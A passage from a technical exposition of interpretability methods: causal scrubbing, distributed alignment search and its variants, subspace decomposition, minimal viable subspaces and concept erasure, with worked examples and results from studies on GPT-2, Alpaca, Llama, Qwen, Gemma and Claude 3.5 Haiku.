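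In one example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, D combines the results with "or", and the third number and component C don't matter. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the method can take A's activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. It can take C's activation from any input. The method works backwards from the output and also replaces the information about the second and third numbers that reaches A, because A doesn't use it under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well on average as it did before the swaps.

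In the addition example, swapping the subspace's activations between two sums that both carry a one partly tests this, because the answer would change if the subspace held more than the carry. Causal scrubbing also randomises the rest of the state wherever the hypothesis implies that it doesn't matter, so it can show that the network depends on something the hypothesis leaves out.

However, causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Geiger and colleagues point out that it never intervenes on the high-level model, so it wouldn't test whether a carry of 0 turns 42 into 32. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the method can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis, because it tests only whether a component groups inputs as predicted. For example, "above 3" and "3 or below" divide the numbers into the same two groups, so the method can't distinguish which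 of them a component's activation represents. A hypothesis that passes both approaches therefore has much better support than one that passes either alone.

### Does a good fit show that the network implements the algorithm?

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's states must map onto the states of the computation in the right order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is trivial, because with few limits on the mapping, almost any system would meet it for almost any computation.

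Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. The system must then pass through states that match the algorithm's and respond to interventions as the algorithm does. Many philosophers want this from a causal explanation, because it answers questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

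The proposal also helps explain how an internal state can represent something. It uses an account of representation in which the state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to be wrong. A carry subspace that passed the swap test would meet all three conditions, because its value would depend on the ones digits, the answer would depend on its value, and after the swap from 30+47 it would wrongly indicate that 7 + 5 doesn't produce a carry.

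More than one algorithm can fit the same network. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that solves the pairs task by computing the answer directly from all four inputs. It also records whether the first pair matches, but no later step uses this record, so changing it has no effect on the answer. The record and the answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so the circuit can be translated into the algorithm that compares each pair first. The definition then counts the circuit as implementing that algorithm, even though a researcher can only imitate a change to "the first pair matches" by replacing the rule that computes the answer. A rotation could not produce this translation. But if there are no limits on the translation, a proof they discuss shows that nearly any network that solves a task fits any algorithm for it.

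The problem can also arise without strange translations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a circuit can fit several algorithms, and an algorithm can fit several circuits. Sun and Toneva also wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, and all 600 had an accuracy of at least 96%, so they could not tell from accuracy which algorithm a network used.

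The networks' internal states were more informative. Sun and Toneva scored how hard it was to distinguish networks running two different algorithms from their states, on a scale from 0 (easy) to 1 (impossible). The score averaged 0.43 for pairs of sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is encouraging, but the algorithms were hand-coded into the networks, and a trained language model may not follow any one algorithm so cleanly.

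An imperfect score also makes it harder to choose between algorithms as explanations of the network. Suppose a network agrees with the carry algorithm on every sum but one. An algorithm with that exception written into it would fit better and, strictly speaking, be the one the network implements. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us call the exception a mistake and may predict new cases better.

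Researchers can only compare algorithms that someone has thought of. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to avoid this limit by learning the high-level model from the network itself. Its examples include a network trained on arithmetic. Researchers then don't have to guess the algorithm, but other high-level models may also fit the same evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers must show that their evidence rules out the alternatives, and that a feature isn't the only possible one just because it can be interpreted.

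Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the objection by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network may implement many algorithms in their sense, but think an algorithm explains the network's behaviour well only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a network decides whether a price lies between two limits by comparing numbers, that algorithm should still predict its answers when the prices are in Turkish lira. An alignment that works only on the inputs used to find it may pass every swap test on those inputs but show little about how the network solves the task in general.

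## How does an algorithm learn which subspace to swap?

In the two-neuron example, a researcher can work out the right direction from the weights. But a layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and nobody knows in advance which mix of them holds the carry or the repeated name. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace from the results of the swaps.

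### Distributed alignment search, step by step

The researcher first chooses a site, a variable in the high-level model and a number of dimensions, k. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed throughout. Training changes only an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect a state but can't stretch it, so that its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and take the states h_b and h_s at the site.
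2. Rotate both states, giving Rh_b and Rh_s.
3. Replace the first k entries of Rh_b with those of Rh_s.
4. Multiply the result by Rᵀ to return to the original coordinates, and let the network finish the base run.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's answer after the matching swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to make that answer more probable.

If the first k rows of R become the columns of P, steps 2 to 4 are the same as the subspace patch h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b). The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

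loss(R) = sum over pairs of −log p_R(y\*)

where y\* is the high-level model's answer for a pair and p_R is the probability that the network gives it after the swap. For the carry, with 17+25 as the base and 30+47 as the source, y\* is 32. Unlike interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), this loss registers small improvements, which gradient descent needs.

In the two-neuron network, suppose we swap along a direction φ degrees away from the one that holds a. For the same base and source as before, this makes a + b equal to 1 + cos 2φ. The first neuron's direction is 20 degrees away, which gives 1.77. The sum rises towards 2 as φ approaches 0, so gradient descent turns the direction that way until the network outputs "true". In larger networks the search can stop at a subspace that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Geiger and colleagues ran it from three random starting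 points and reported the best result.

The loss doesn't determine k, so researchers have to try several values. They also need fresh pairs to check that the subspace works beyond its training data. Geiger and colleagues set test pairs aside, but the accuracies in their main tables are for the training pairs. This matters little in their first experiment, where they trained an R of at most 1,024 entries on 640,000 pairs. It matters more in their second, where they trained an R of about 590,000 entries on at most 24,000 pairs.

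### Equality, and an entailment variable that came apart

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on the task of comparing two pairs of shapes and looked for a subspace for each comparison. In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, they reached an IIA of 100% with eight dimensions per comparison and 88% with one. The best result they found for groups of unrotated neurons was 73%, where chance is 50%.

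Such a subspace could hold the shapes, with later layers comparing them. To test this, they kept the subspace for the first comparison fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to find the identity of the first shape. The accuracy was 51%, so the subspace seems to hold the result of the comparison rather than the shapes.

In the second experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word. For example, "a man is in a taxi" entails "a man is in a car". A negation reverses the relation, so "people aren't playing sitars" doesn't entail "people aren't playing instruments". The high-level model had two yes/no variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second. In layer 9 of a BERT model trained for this task, Geiger and colleagues found a 256-dimensional subspace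 for each variable, and the two together had an IIA of 100%.

They then trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace, as before. This time, half of the subspace's dimensions could carry the identity of a word with 97% to 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore probably stored the two words themselves rather than the entailment relation between them. The original test couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because copying both words from the source also copies their relation.

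Swapping one word can distinguish a subspace that stores that word from one that stores the verdict. Suppose the base pair is "dog" and "mammal", and the source pair is "Airedale" and "terrier". The first word entails the second in both pairs, so swapping a stored verdict would not change the answer. Swapping only the second word gives "dog" and "terrier", and the answer should change, because not every dog is a terrier.

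The same results show that DAS can miss a good subspace. Geiger and colleagues reached 94% when they searched the whole state for a 64-dimensional subspace representing a word's identity, and 97% when they searched for one inside a 128-dimensional entailment subspace. The first search could have chosen the same 64 dimensions, so gradient descent must have stopped too early or in the wrong place.

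A subspace can also get a middling score because it holds a different variable from the one sought. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". They used DAS to look for the final answer and found an early site with an IIA of about 78%. In most of the inputs on which the swaps worked reliably, "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. This suggests that the subspace held only C. A subspace that held exactly C would score 81% on random pairs, close to the observed 78%. When Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable, they found a near-perfect subspace for it at another site.

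### Learning the number of dimensions: Boundless DAS

Trying every k is impractical in a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, let gradient descent choose k as well, in a version called Boundless DAS. Step 3 above replaces each rotated coordinate either completely or not at all, and gradient descent can't adjust a choice like that gradually. They instead gave each coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1. For a subspace that starts at the first coordinate, the weight is approximately

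m_i = sigmoid((b − i)/β)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. After the swap, the coordinate is (1 − m_i) times its base value plus m_i times its source value. Training adjusts the boundary b while the researcher gradually lowers β from 50 to 0.1. With b = 300 and β = 50, coordinate 250 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 350 a weight of 0.27. By the time β reaches 0.1, these weights are practically 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, the team rounded every weight to 0 or 1.

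Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $2.50 and $7.50, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task.

| Algorithm | Variables that the swap exchanges | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
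|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | The two limits together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

In one pair, the base price is $1.50 with a range of $2.50 to $7.50, and the source price is $9.50 with a range of $3.50 to $8.50. The right answer to both is "no". But the source price is above its lower limit and the base price is below its upper limit, so swapping the lower-limit variable from the source into the base should give "yes". Swapping a subspace that carried only the source's answer would give "no" instead.

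The first two algorithms did far better than the other two, which is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each limit. Wu and colleagues found the variables most clearly around layer 10 of 32, at the position just after the price, and again at the last token. Each successful subspace used roughly 200 to 400 of the state's 4,096 dimensions (5% to 10%).

They chose the best rotation on one set of pairs and measured accuracy on another. A subspace trained only with the range $5.49 to $8.49 did just as well with $2.51 to $5.51 (an IIA of 0.95, against 0.94 in training). The best IIA for the two-limit algorithm was 0.83 when they added irrelevant sentences to the prompt, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

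These checks matter because DAS can exploit accidental structure. On the shapes task, Geiger and colleagues could raise IIA even in a network with random weights, as long as its hidden layer was much wider than its input. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised copy of Alpaca's architecture. The best subspace reached 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. They also found a subspace that made the random network favour the words "dog" and "give". Accuracy fell to 0% in every robustness check, which distinguished this accidental subspace from the ones in Alpaca.

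A large subspace doesn't guarantee success on new problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit addition. Boundless DAS kept just over half of the dimensions in each of two versions of a model. On held-out problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The models may still have a carry variable, because DAS can miss variables that the network represents in a highly nonlinear way, as Wu and colleagues point out.

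### Dividing the state without a high-level model

Other methods divide the state using only the activations, so the researcher doesn't need a hypothesis about the task. The simplest, principal component analysis (PCA), picks the direction along which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. But a network's states may vary a lot in ways that don't affect the task, and a variable that decides the answer may account for little of the variation.

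A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many more directions than the state has dimensions. It computes its features f and the rebuilt state ĥ as follows:

f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction ĥ and penalises the total size of the features, so only a few are active on any input. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and there are too many directions for them all to be perpendicular. A feature tends to stand for one value, such as "the previous word is *under*", while a variable such as "the previous word" can take thousands of values. A researcher therefore has to group many features to get a subspace for the variable.

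Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such groups directly. They start from the fact that a variable can take only one value at a time, so if the previous word is "under", it can't also be "the". For example, states in three dimensions might each be the sum of one of three arrows in the horizontal plane and one of two arrows along the vertical axis. The states lie along three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has close neighbours, but they spread out when projected onto a vertical plane that mixes the two groups. The right division is therefore the one that brings neighbours closest together.

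Neighbour distance minimisation applies a rotation R to each state, then splits the rotated coordinates into subspaces according to a list of sizes. For each state, it finds the nearest other state within each subspace. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours. The method starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges any two that remain strongly dependent on each other.

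Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 small, using the circuits that other researchers had already worked out for the apple task and for comparing years. In each of five tests, they changed one piece of information, such as the repeated name or its position, and patched each subspace in turn. If the division is good, one subspace should produce most of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the effects are equal and close to 1 when a single subspace has nearly all of the effect. The table gives averages over the five tests.

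| Division of the state | Effects as measured | Divided by subspace size | Divided by variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Groups of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA (better of two versions) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The new method clearly beats PCA, but its lead over SAE features comes entirely from the adjustments for size and variance. Without them, the two score almost the same, and the SAE groups do better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also reported results for the settings that did best on these tests, which probably makes their method look a little better than it is.

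The subspaces often make sense on inspection. For one occurrence of the word "a", Huang and Hahn found that four subspaces held the current word, the word before it, its position in the text and the topic. They also told Qwen2.5-1.5B that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked it for the field of the prize. One subspace mattered when the model recalled "Physics" from training, and another when it copied "Literature" from the prompt. Some small subspaces had no clear meaning, though. In language models, each subspace started with at least 32 dimensions, so a yes/no variable that needs only one or two would share a subspace with other information.

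### Narrowing the search with optimal transport

DAS needs a separate training run for every site a researcher wants to try. *PLOT* describes a way to choose the site first, by comparing effects on the output. The method swaps each variable of the high-level model across many pairs of inputs and records the changes in the answer as that variable's signature. It does the same for each candidate site in the network. A carry in binary addition, for example, affects particular digits of the answer, so a site that holds the carry should have a similar signature.

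Optimal transport, a mathematical technique, then matches the two sets of signatures. It divides each variable's weight among one or more sites so that the weighted sum of squared distances between matched signatures is as small as possible. The method can first match variables to whole layers, then repeat this on smaller parts of the best layer. The researcher uses a second set of pairs to choose how many parts to swap and how strongly, and a third to measure IIA. The researcher can stop there or run DAS in the chosen layer.

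| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS at every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of shapes | 0.993 (4 seconds) | not tested | 0.997 (184 seconds) |
| Four-bit binary addition | 0.936 (20 seconds) | 0.991 (15 seconds) | 0.991 (55 seconds) |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 0.861 (68 minutes) | 0.875 (25 minutes) | 0.896 (510 minutes) |

On multiple choice, the combined method took about a twentieth as long as the full search and was two percentage points less accurate. The loss came almost entirely from the variable for the answer's position (0.881 against 0.922), while the scores for the answer's letter were nearly equal. DAS is also faster than PLOT's fine-grained stage, so PLOT seems most useful for choosing the layer.

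### Learning from the model's own answers

Both DAS and PLOT need an algorithm that can compute the right answer after a swap. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe that the training signal uses only this answer, not the steps that lead to it. Their method replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the model's choice among them.

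Suppose the base is a multiple-choice question with the labels X, C, P and A, and the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. Dividing each probability by their total gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which Muratore and Mathis call the model's reading. The source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and the model chooses D, the fourth option. The base run should take on the source's reading, so after the swap the model should choose the base question's fourth option, A. Training adjusts the subspace to bring the base run's reading after the swap closer to the source's. This doesn't require the correct answers, and any two questions can form a pair.

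With the same data and amount of training, the method did about as well as DAS. Its main advantage is on questions the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma-2-2B answered 80% correctly. They swapped the subspace between held-out questions and counted how often the model gave the answer it had given to the source question. On the 111 pairs where that answer was wrong, a subspace trained on the model's own readings transferred it 86% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on the correct answers. The correct answers describe the task, but a researcher studying what the model's state contains also needs to predict its mistakes.

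The method can also steer the model toward a chosen answer without any source input. Muratore and Mathis trained a second component that converts a desired reading into a change within the subspace. The model then gave the chosen answer 95% of the time on multiple choice, but only 64% of the time for the carry, where chance is 50%. The approach is also limited for the carry because the researcher still has to solve the problem to list the possible answers, which are the sum with the carry and the sum without it.

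### How Llama counts through the months

Researchers can also use DAS to follow a calculation through a network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models' internal states represent the months in a circle, so the model might answer by moving six steps round it.

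For each kind of question (months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition), they trained separate subspaces at the last token for the starting point, the number of steps and the result. They tried up to 8 or 16 dimensions, depending on the task, and the largest size usually worked best. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of steps with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the result. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that MLP.

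This doesn't show what form the result takes. A subspace trained to carry the answer "February" might hold the month, or it might hold the number 14 (6 + 8, since August is the eighth month), which later layers convert into February. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two by patching between tasks. When they moved the subspace's content from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. Patching from the question about August into a sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both answers, the predicted number appeared in over 60% of cases, and a month never did. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers, so at this point the model has computed the sum but hasn't yet reduced it to a month.

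Feucht and colleagues also used the subspaces to identify individual neurons. For ordinary addition, they found 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely within the subspace for the result, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas accuracy was still 86% when they set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead. Almost all the neurons they identified for months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28. They studied only one model and only counting forwards, and they didn't work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.

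## How small is the subspace, and does it serve only one task?

Wu and colleagues found subspaces of 200 to 400 dimensions in Alpaca, while Feucht and colleagues needed at most 16 dimensions to swap a month or a number in Llama. Neither result rules out a smaller subspace that works as well. Researchers look for the smallest one partly because two dimensions are much easier to study than 400, and partly because a small subspace has less room for information about other tasks.

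### What counts as the smallest subspace

To define the smallest subspace, take many pairs of base and source inputs. Let e_i be the change in the output when a researcher patches the whole state for pair i, and e_i(P) the change when the researcher patches only the subspace P. The list of all the e_i(P) is the subspace's intervention profile. The share of the whole-state effect that it accounts for is

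share(P) = 1 − (sum of (e_i − e_i(P))²) / (sum of e_i²)

The formula compares the effects pair by pair because a patch whose effect was too large on half of the pairs and too small on the other half could still have the right average effect. The minimal rank is the lowest rank at which some subspace reaches a chosen share, such as 95%. It depends on the site, the inputs, the output measure and the chosen share, so a rank means little without them.

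### Why the directions that vary most may not matter

A small example shows how badly PCA can go wrong as a way of choosing a small subspace. Suppose a state has three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9, 1 and 1, and the later layers compute the output

y = 0.1h_1 + h_2

so the readout is (0.1, 1, 0). The first principal component is h_1, which holds 9/11 of the activation variance, or 82%. The variance of the output is 0.1² × 9 + 1² × 1 = 1.09. Of this, h_1 contributes only 0.09, or 8%. PCA also has no reason to prefer h_2 to h_3, because they vary equally, although h_2 supplies most of the output and h_3 has no effect on it.

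Projecting the state onto the readout direction instead preserves the output y exactly, because y depends only on the state's component along that direction. The minimal rank is therefore one, and this direction holds only about 10% of the activation variance.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) expresses the importance of a direction as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. If sensitivity is the squared readout weight, the three coordinates score 0.09, 1 and 0. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) uses the same two factors to decide how far a layer can shrink. It treats a direction as worth keeping only if the data vary along it and the output depends on it.

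The same thing happens in real models. In GPT-2, Salfati kept only the eight directions with the most variance in the residual stream between blocks 3 and 8. These directions held about 95% of the variance, but the model's perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) nudged GPT-2's final state the same distance along different directions and measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence averaged 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output was most sensitive.

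However, some tasks aren't low-rank even when directions are chosen by their effect. Across six models, Quemy needed 71% to 88% of the dimensions to keep perplexity on ordinary text within 5% of its normal value. In GPT-2, eight dimensions were enough for 34% of tokens, while 39% needed more than 128, and the latter were more often rare words. Yet six numbers computed from a middle layer's state accounted for 72% of the variation in how uncertain the model was about the next word. The minimal rank therefore depends on the task as well as the layer.

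### Low rank near the output

At the end of the network, a low rank is guaranteed. Leaving aside the rescaling step, the logits of two possible answers, A and B, are w_A·h and w_B·h, where h is the final state and w_A and w_B are fixed vectors. Their difference is (w_A − w_B)·h, so the component of h along the single direction w_A − w_B determines which answer has the higher logit, however difficult the question was. With n possible answers, n − 1 directions are enough.

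We therefore learn little about how a network solves a yes/no task from finding a one-dimensional subspace in its last few layers. Finding one in a middle layer is more interesting, but the network may have already computed its answer by then, in which case one direction may be enough to carry that answer through the remaining layers.

### Searching for a minimal viable subspace

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) designed a search for the smallest subspace that can support a task, which they call the minimal viable subspace. Kean had earlier helped identify a human brain network that specialises in formal reasoning, and the two wanted to know whether language models contain something similar.

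In their task, the model judges short arguments such as "If the cup is small, it is red. The cup is red. Therefore, the cup is small." It answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. Here the right answer is 2, because a large cup could also be red. Half of the arguments are valid, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

At a chosen layer, the method replaces the state h at every token position with

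μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where the k columns of U span the subspace and μ is the average state on unrelated text. This operation, called retention, keeps the variation inside the subspace and removes everything else. The later layers then run as usual. Gradient descent adjusts U to reduce

loss(U) = average over prompts of KL(p ‖ p_U)

where p holds the intact model's probabilities for the next token and p_U holds its probabilities after retention. The search needs neither correct answers nor a proposed algorithm, unlike DAS, because it only tries to preserve what the model already does.

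Kean and Boix-Adsera ran the search with several ranks at 15 depths in each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. They scored each subspace by its recovery:

recovery = (accuracy after retention − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

For example, if retention lowers accuracy from 0.99 to 0.96 and chance is 0.50, recovery is 0.46/0.49, or 94%. The smallest rank we find that reaches a chosen recovery is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because gradient descent can miss good subspaces, as it can in DAS.

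This problem occurred in practice with Qwen. From layer 6 on, a single coordinate held 99.98% of the variance, and between layers 6 and 14 the search stalled at a loss near 0.69. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the loss when a model gives two answers equal probability and the intact model gives one of them all the probability. When Kean and Boix-Adsera placed two coordinates in the subspace in advance, counting them towards its rank, the loss at layer 6 fell from about 0.67 to 0.003. The earlier failures therefore came from the search, not from too low a rank.

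### One or two dimensions for logic

The required rank fell with depth. Two of the 4,096 dimensions were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, and one of the 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Probes first decoded an argument's validity almost perfectly at about the same depth, by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma.

After retention of these subspaces, the two models' average accuracy was 0.99, 0.96 and 0.96 on three test sets, which had new content, new ways of phrasing the rule and made-up words. Kean and Boix-Adsera then ran the opposite test and ablated the same subspace:

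μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Average accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.51 on the first set and from 0.97 to about 0.50 on the other two. Accuracy stayed almost the same on factual questions, word recall, multiplication and the Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a colour word), as did the models' predictions on ordinary text. Retention, by contrast, reduced accuracy on these control tasks to chance or below.

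The ablation result is better evidence of specificity than the retention result. Removing one or two dimensions out of about 4,000 was enough to reduce logical judgement to guessing, which is more surprising than the failure of the control tasks when only the subspace was retained. Almost any two dimensions would probably fail to carry the answers to multiplication problems and factual questions.

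Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret the subspaces as specialised machinery for logic, but a subspace that only carried the verdict "valid" or "invalid" would also pass both tests. The models could work out the verdict in earlier layers, using many more dimensions, and then pass it on along one direction. In Qwen, valid and invalid arguments did form two separate groups within the subspace. In Gemma, the states in a two-dimensional subspace also clustered by type of argument, which suggests that the subspace held somewhat more than the verdict.

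PrOntoQA, the control task closest to logic, was an exception. It asks for several steps of deduction about invented categories, for example whether Hannah is a snick if she is a blint and all blints are snicks. Both ablation and retention affected performance on it, so the subspace seems to contribute to longer deductions but not to be enough for them. We might expect this if the model must also keep track of intermediate conclusions. Qwen's result is harder to interpret because Qwen got only 74% of these questions right before any intervention, compared with 99% for Gemma.

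### A subspace that carried only the answers "1" and "2"

Most of the control tasks used the same answers as the logic task, 1 and 2. If the subspace merely controlled the choice between these digits, disrupting it would therefore have harmed the control tasks too. To check for this, Kean and Boix-Adsera gave the models the same factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with the labels A and B. The intact models' scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two sets of labels.

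At the last layer tested in Qwen, removing the two-dimensional logic subspace reduced accuracy on the factual questions to 0% when the answers were labelled 1 and 2, but had no effect when they were labelled A and B. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model had presumably stopped giving either digit, which counted as a wrong answer. This late subspace had kept the logic task working only because it carried the digits. In Gemma, the choice of labels mattered less, and accuracy fell with every format.

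The middle-layer subspaces passed this check, since removing them did not hurt performance on the factual questions. The late-layer result shows that the check is necessary, because searching only for the lowest rank tends to lead to the end of the network, where a small subspace is least informative.

### In-context learning and character counting

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a small subspace behind in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and then a new case. The model's accuracy was 66% with intact examples and 40% with corrupted ones, for instance examples whose answers had been shuffled.

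Patching the whole layer 30 state at the last token from the intact prompt into the corrupted one raised accuracy to 65.5%. Patching only a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, closing 79% of the gap. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions restored none of the lost accuracy.

Tang and colleagues also tried to make the model apply a different relation by patching in states from another prompt. The model applied the new relation 58.8% of the time when they patched the learned subspace, 3.3% with a subspace learned from an unrelated task, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same rank, and 2.5% with no patch. The comparison with the unrelated task is more useful than the one with the random subspace because it shows that a subspace that matters for one task doesn't automatically control another.

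Tang and colleagues kept 73 directions, enough to capture 98% of the covariance between the states and the target outputs, but a smaller subspace might have had the same effect. Layer 30 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the subspace there may hold a good deal of information about the answer itself, as well as the rule for finding it.

Character counting gives a clearer case, because the variable is a known number. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers computed the average layer 2 state for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance.

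PCA is safer here than in the three-coordinate example because averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to the count. It still doesn't guarantee that the model uses these directions, so Gurnee and colleagues tested them. Removing the counting subspace worsened the model's predictions much more than removing a random subspace of the same rank, but only when the next token was a line break. They also took a sentence that stopped after 42 characters and, within the six dimensions only, replaced the average for 42 with the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

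Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found this way may represent more than one variable, since networks can store many features in overlapping directions. They think this is less likely for character count because it is active at almost every token, which leaves fewer tokens where other features could use the same directions.

### Sufficient, necessary and unique

A subspace can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Suppose a network stores a variable y, either 0 or 1, in two coordinates, so its state is (y, y). The later layers answer "yes" if the coordinates sum to more than 0.5. The table shows what happens when a researcher keeps or removes a single direction.

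| Direction | If the researcher keeps only this direction | If the researcher removes it | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | Always right | Always right | Yes | No |
| Second coordinate | Always right | Always right | Yes | No |
| Diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | Always right | Always "no" | Yes | Yes |

Removing either coordinate has no effect because the other still holds y. Removing the diagonal deletes both copies at once.

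The diagonal passes both tests, and so does any direction within 30 degrees of it. For example, keeping only the direction at 20 degrees gives a sum of 1.77 when y is 1, so the network answers correctly. Removing that direction leaves 0.23, so the network always answers "no". A subspace that is both sufficient and necessary can therefore still miss part of the variable and include part of something else.

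A tolerance creates the same ambiguity. In the earlier example with the readout (0.1, 1, 0), h_2 alone accounts for 92% of the output variance. If the researcher requires only 90%, h_2 and the exact readout direction each count as a minimal subspace.

Trained networks contain backups too, as the apple task showed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes five small networks trained independently on the same task, each with at least two components that carried the answer. The combined rank of these components was never more than six, so a low rank doesn't guarantee that a researcher has found the only copy.

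### Erasing every copy that a probe can read

Researchers often remove the direction that a probe found and treat the drop in accuracy as a measure of how much the network needs the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) criticises this test using a state that holds two copies of the same information. If the network reads the removed copy, accuracy collapses even though the information is still in the state. If it reads the other copy, accuracy doesn't change even though the network depends on the information. Neither result shows whether the network could do without the information.

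A simple check is to train a new probe after the ablation. Jiang did this in small networks trained to track a quantity through a sequence, such as how many brackets are open. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Concept erasure is a more thorough test. The researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Elazar and colleagues used this method in the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. Jiang then removed the complete set of directions while the network was running and compared the damage with the effect of removing random subspaces of the same size. In two pretrained models, erasure eliminated 71% and 89% of the accuracy above chance, while removing random subspaces eliminated less than 3%. Removing the first probe direction alone had lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.02% on the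 task of judging whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s.

The comparison with removing random directions matters because erasure can remove dozens of directions, and removing that many can damage a network regardless of what information they contain. Erasure guarantees only that linear probes can't recover the erased information, so the network may still encode it nonlinearly.

### Three interventions on answer correctness

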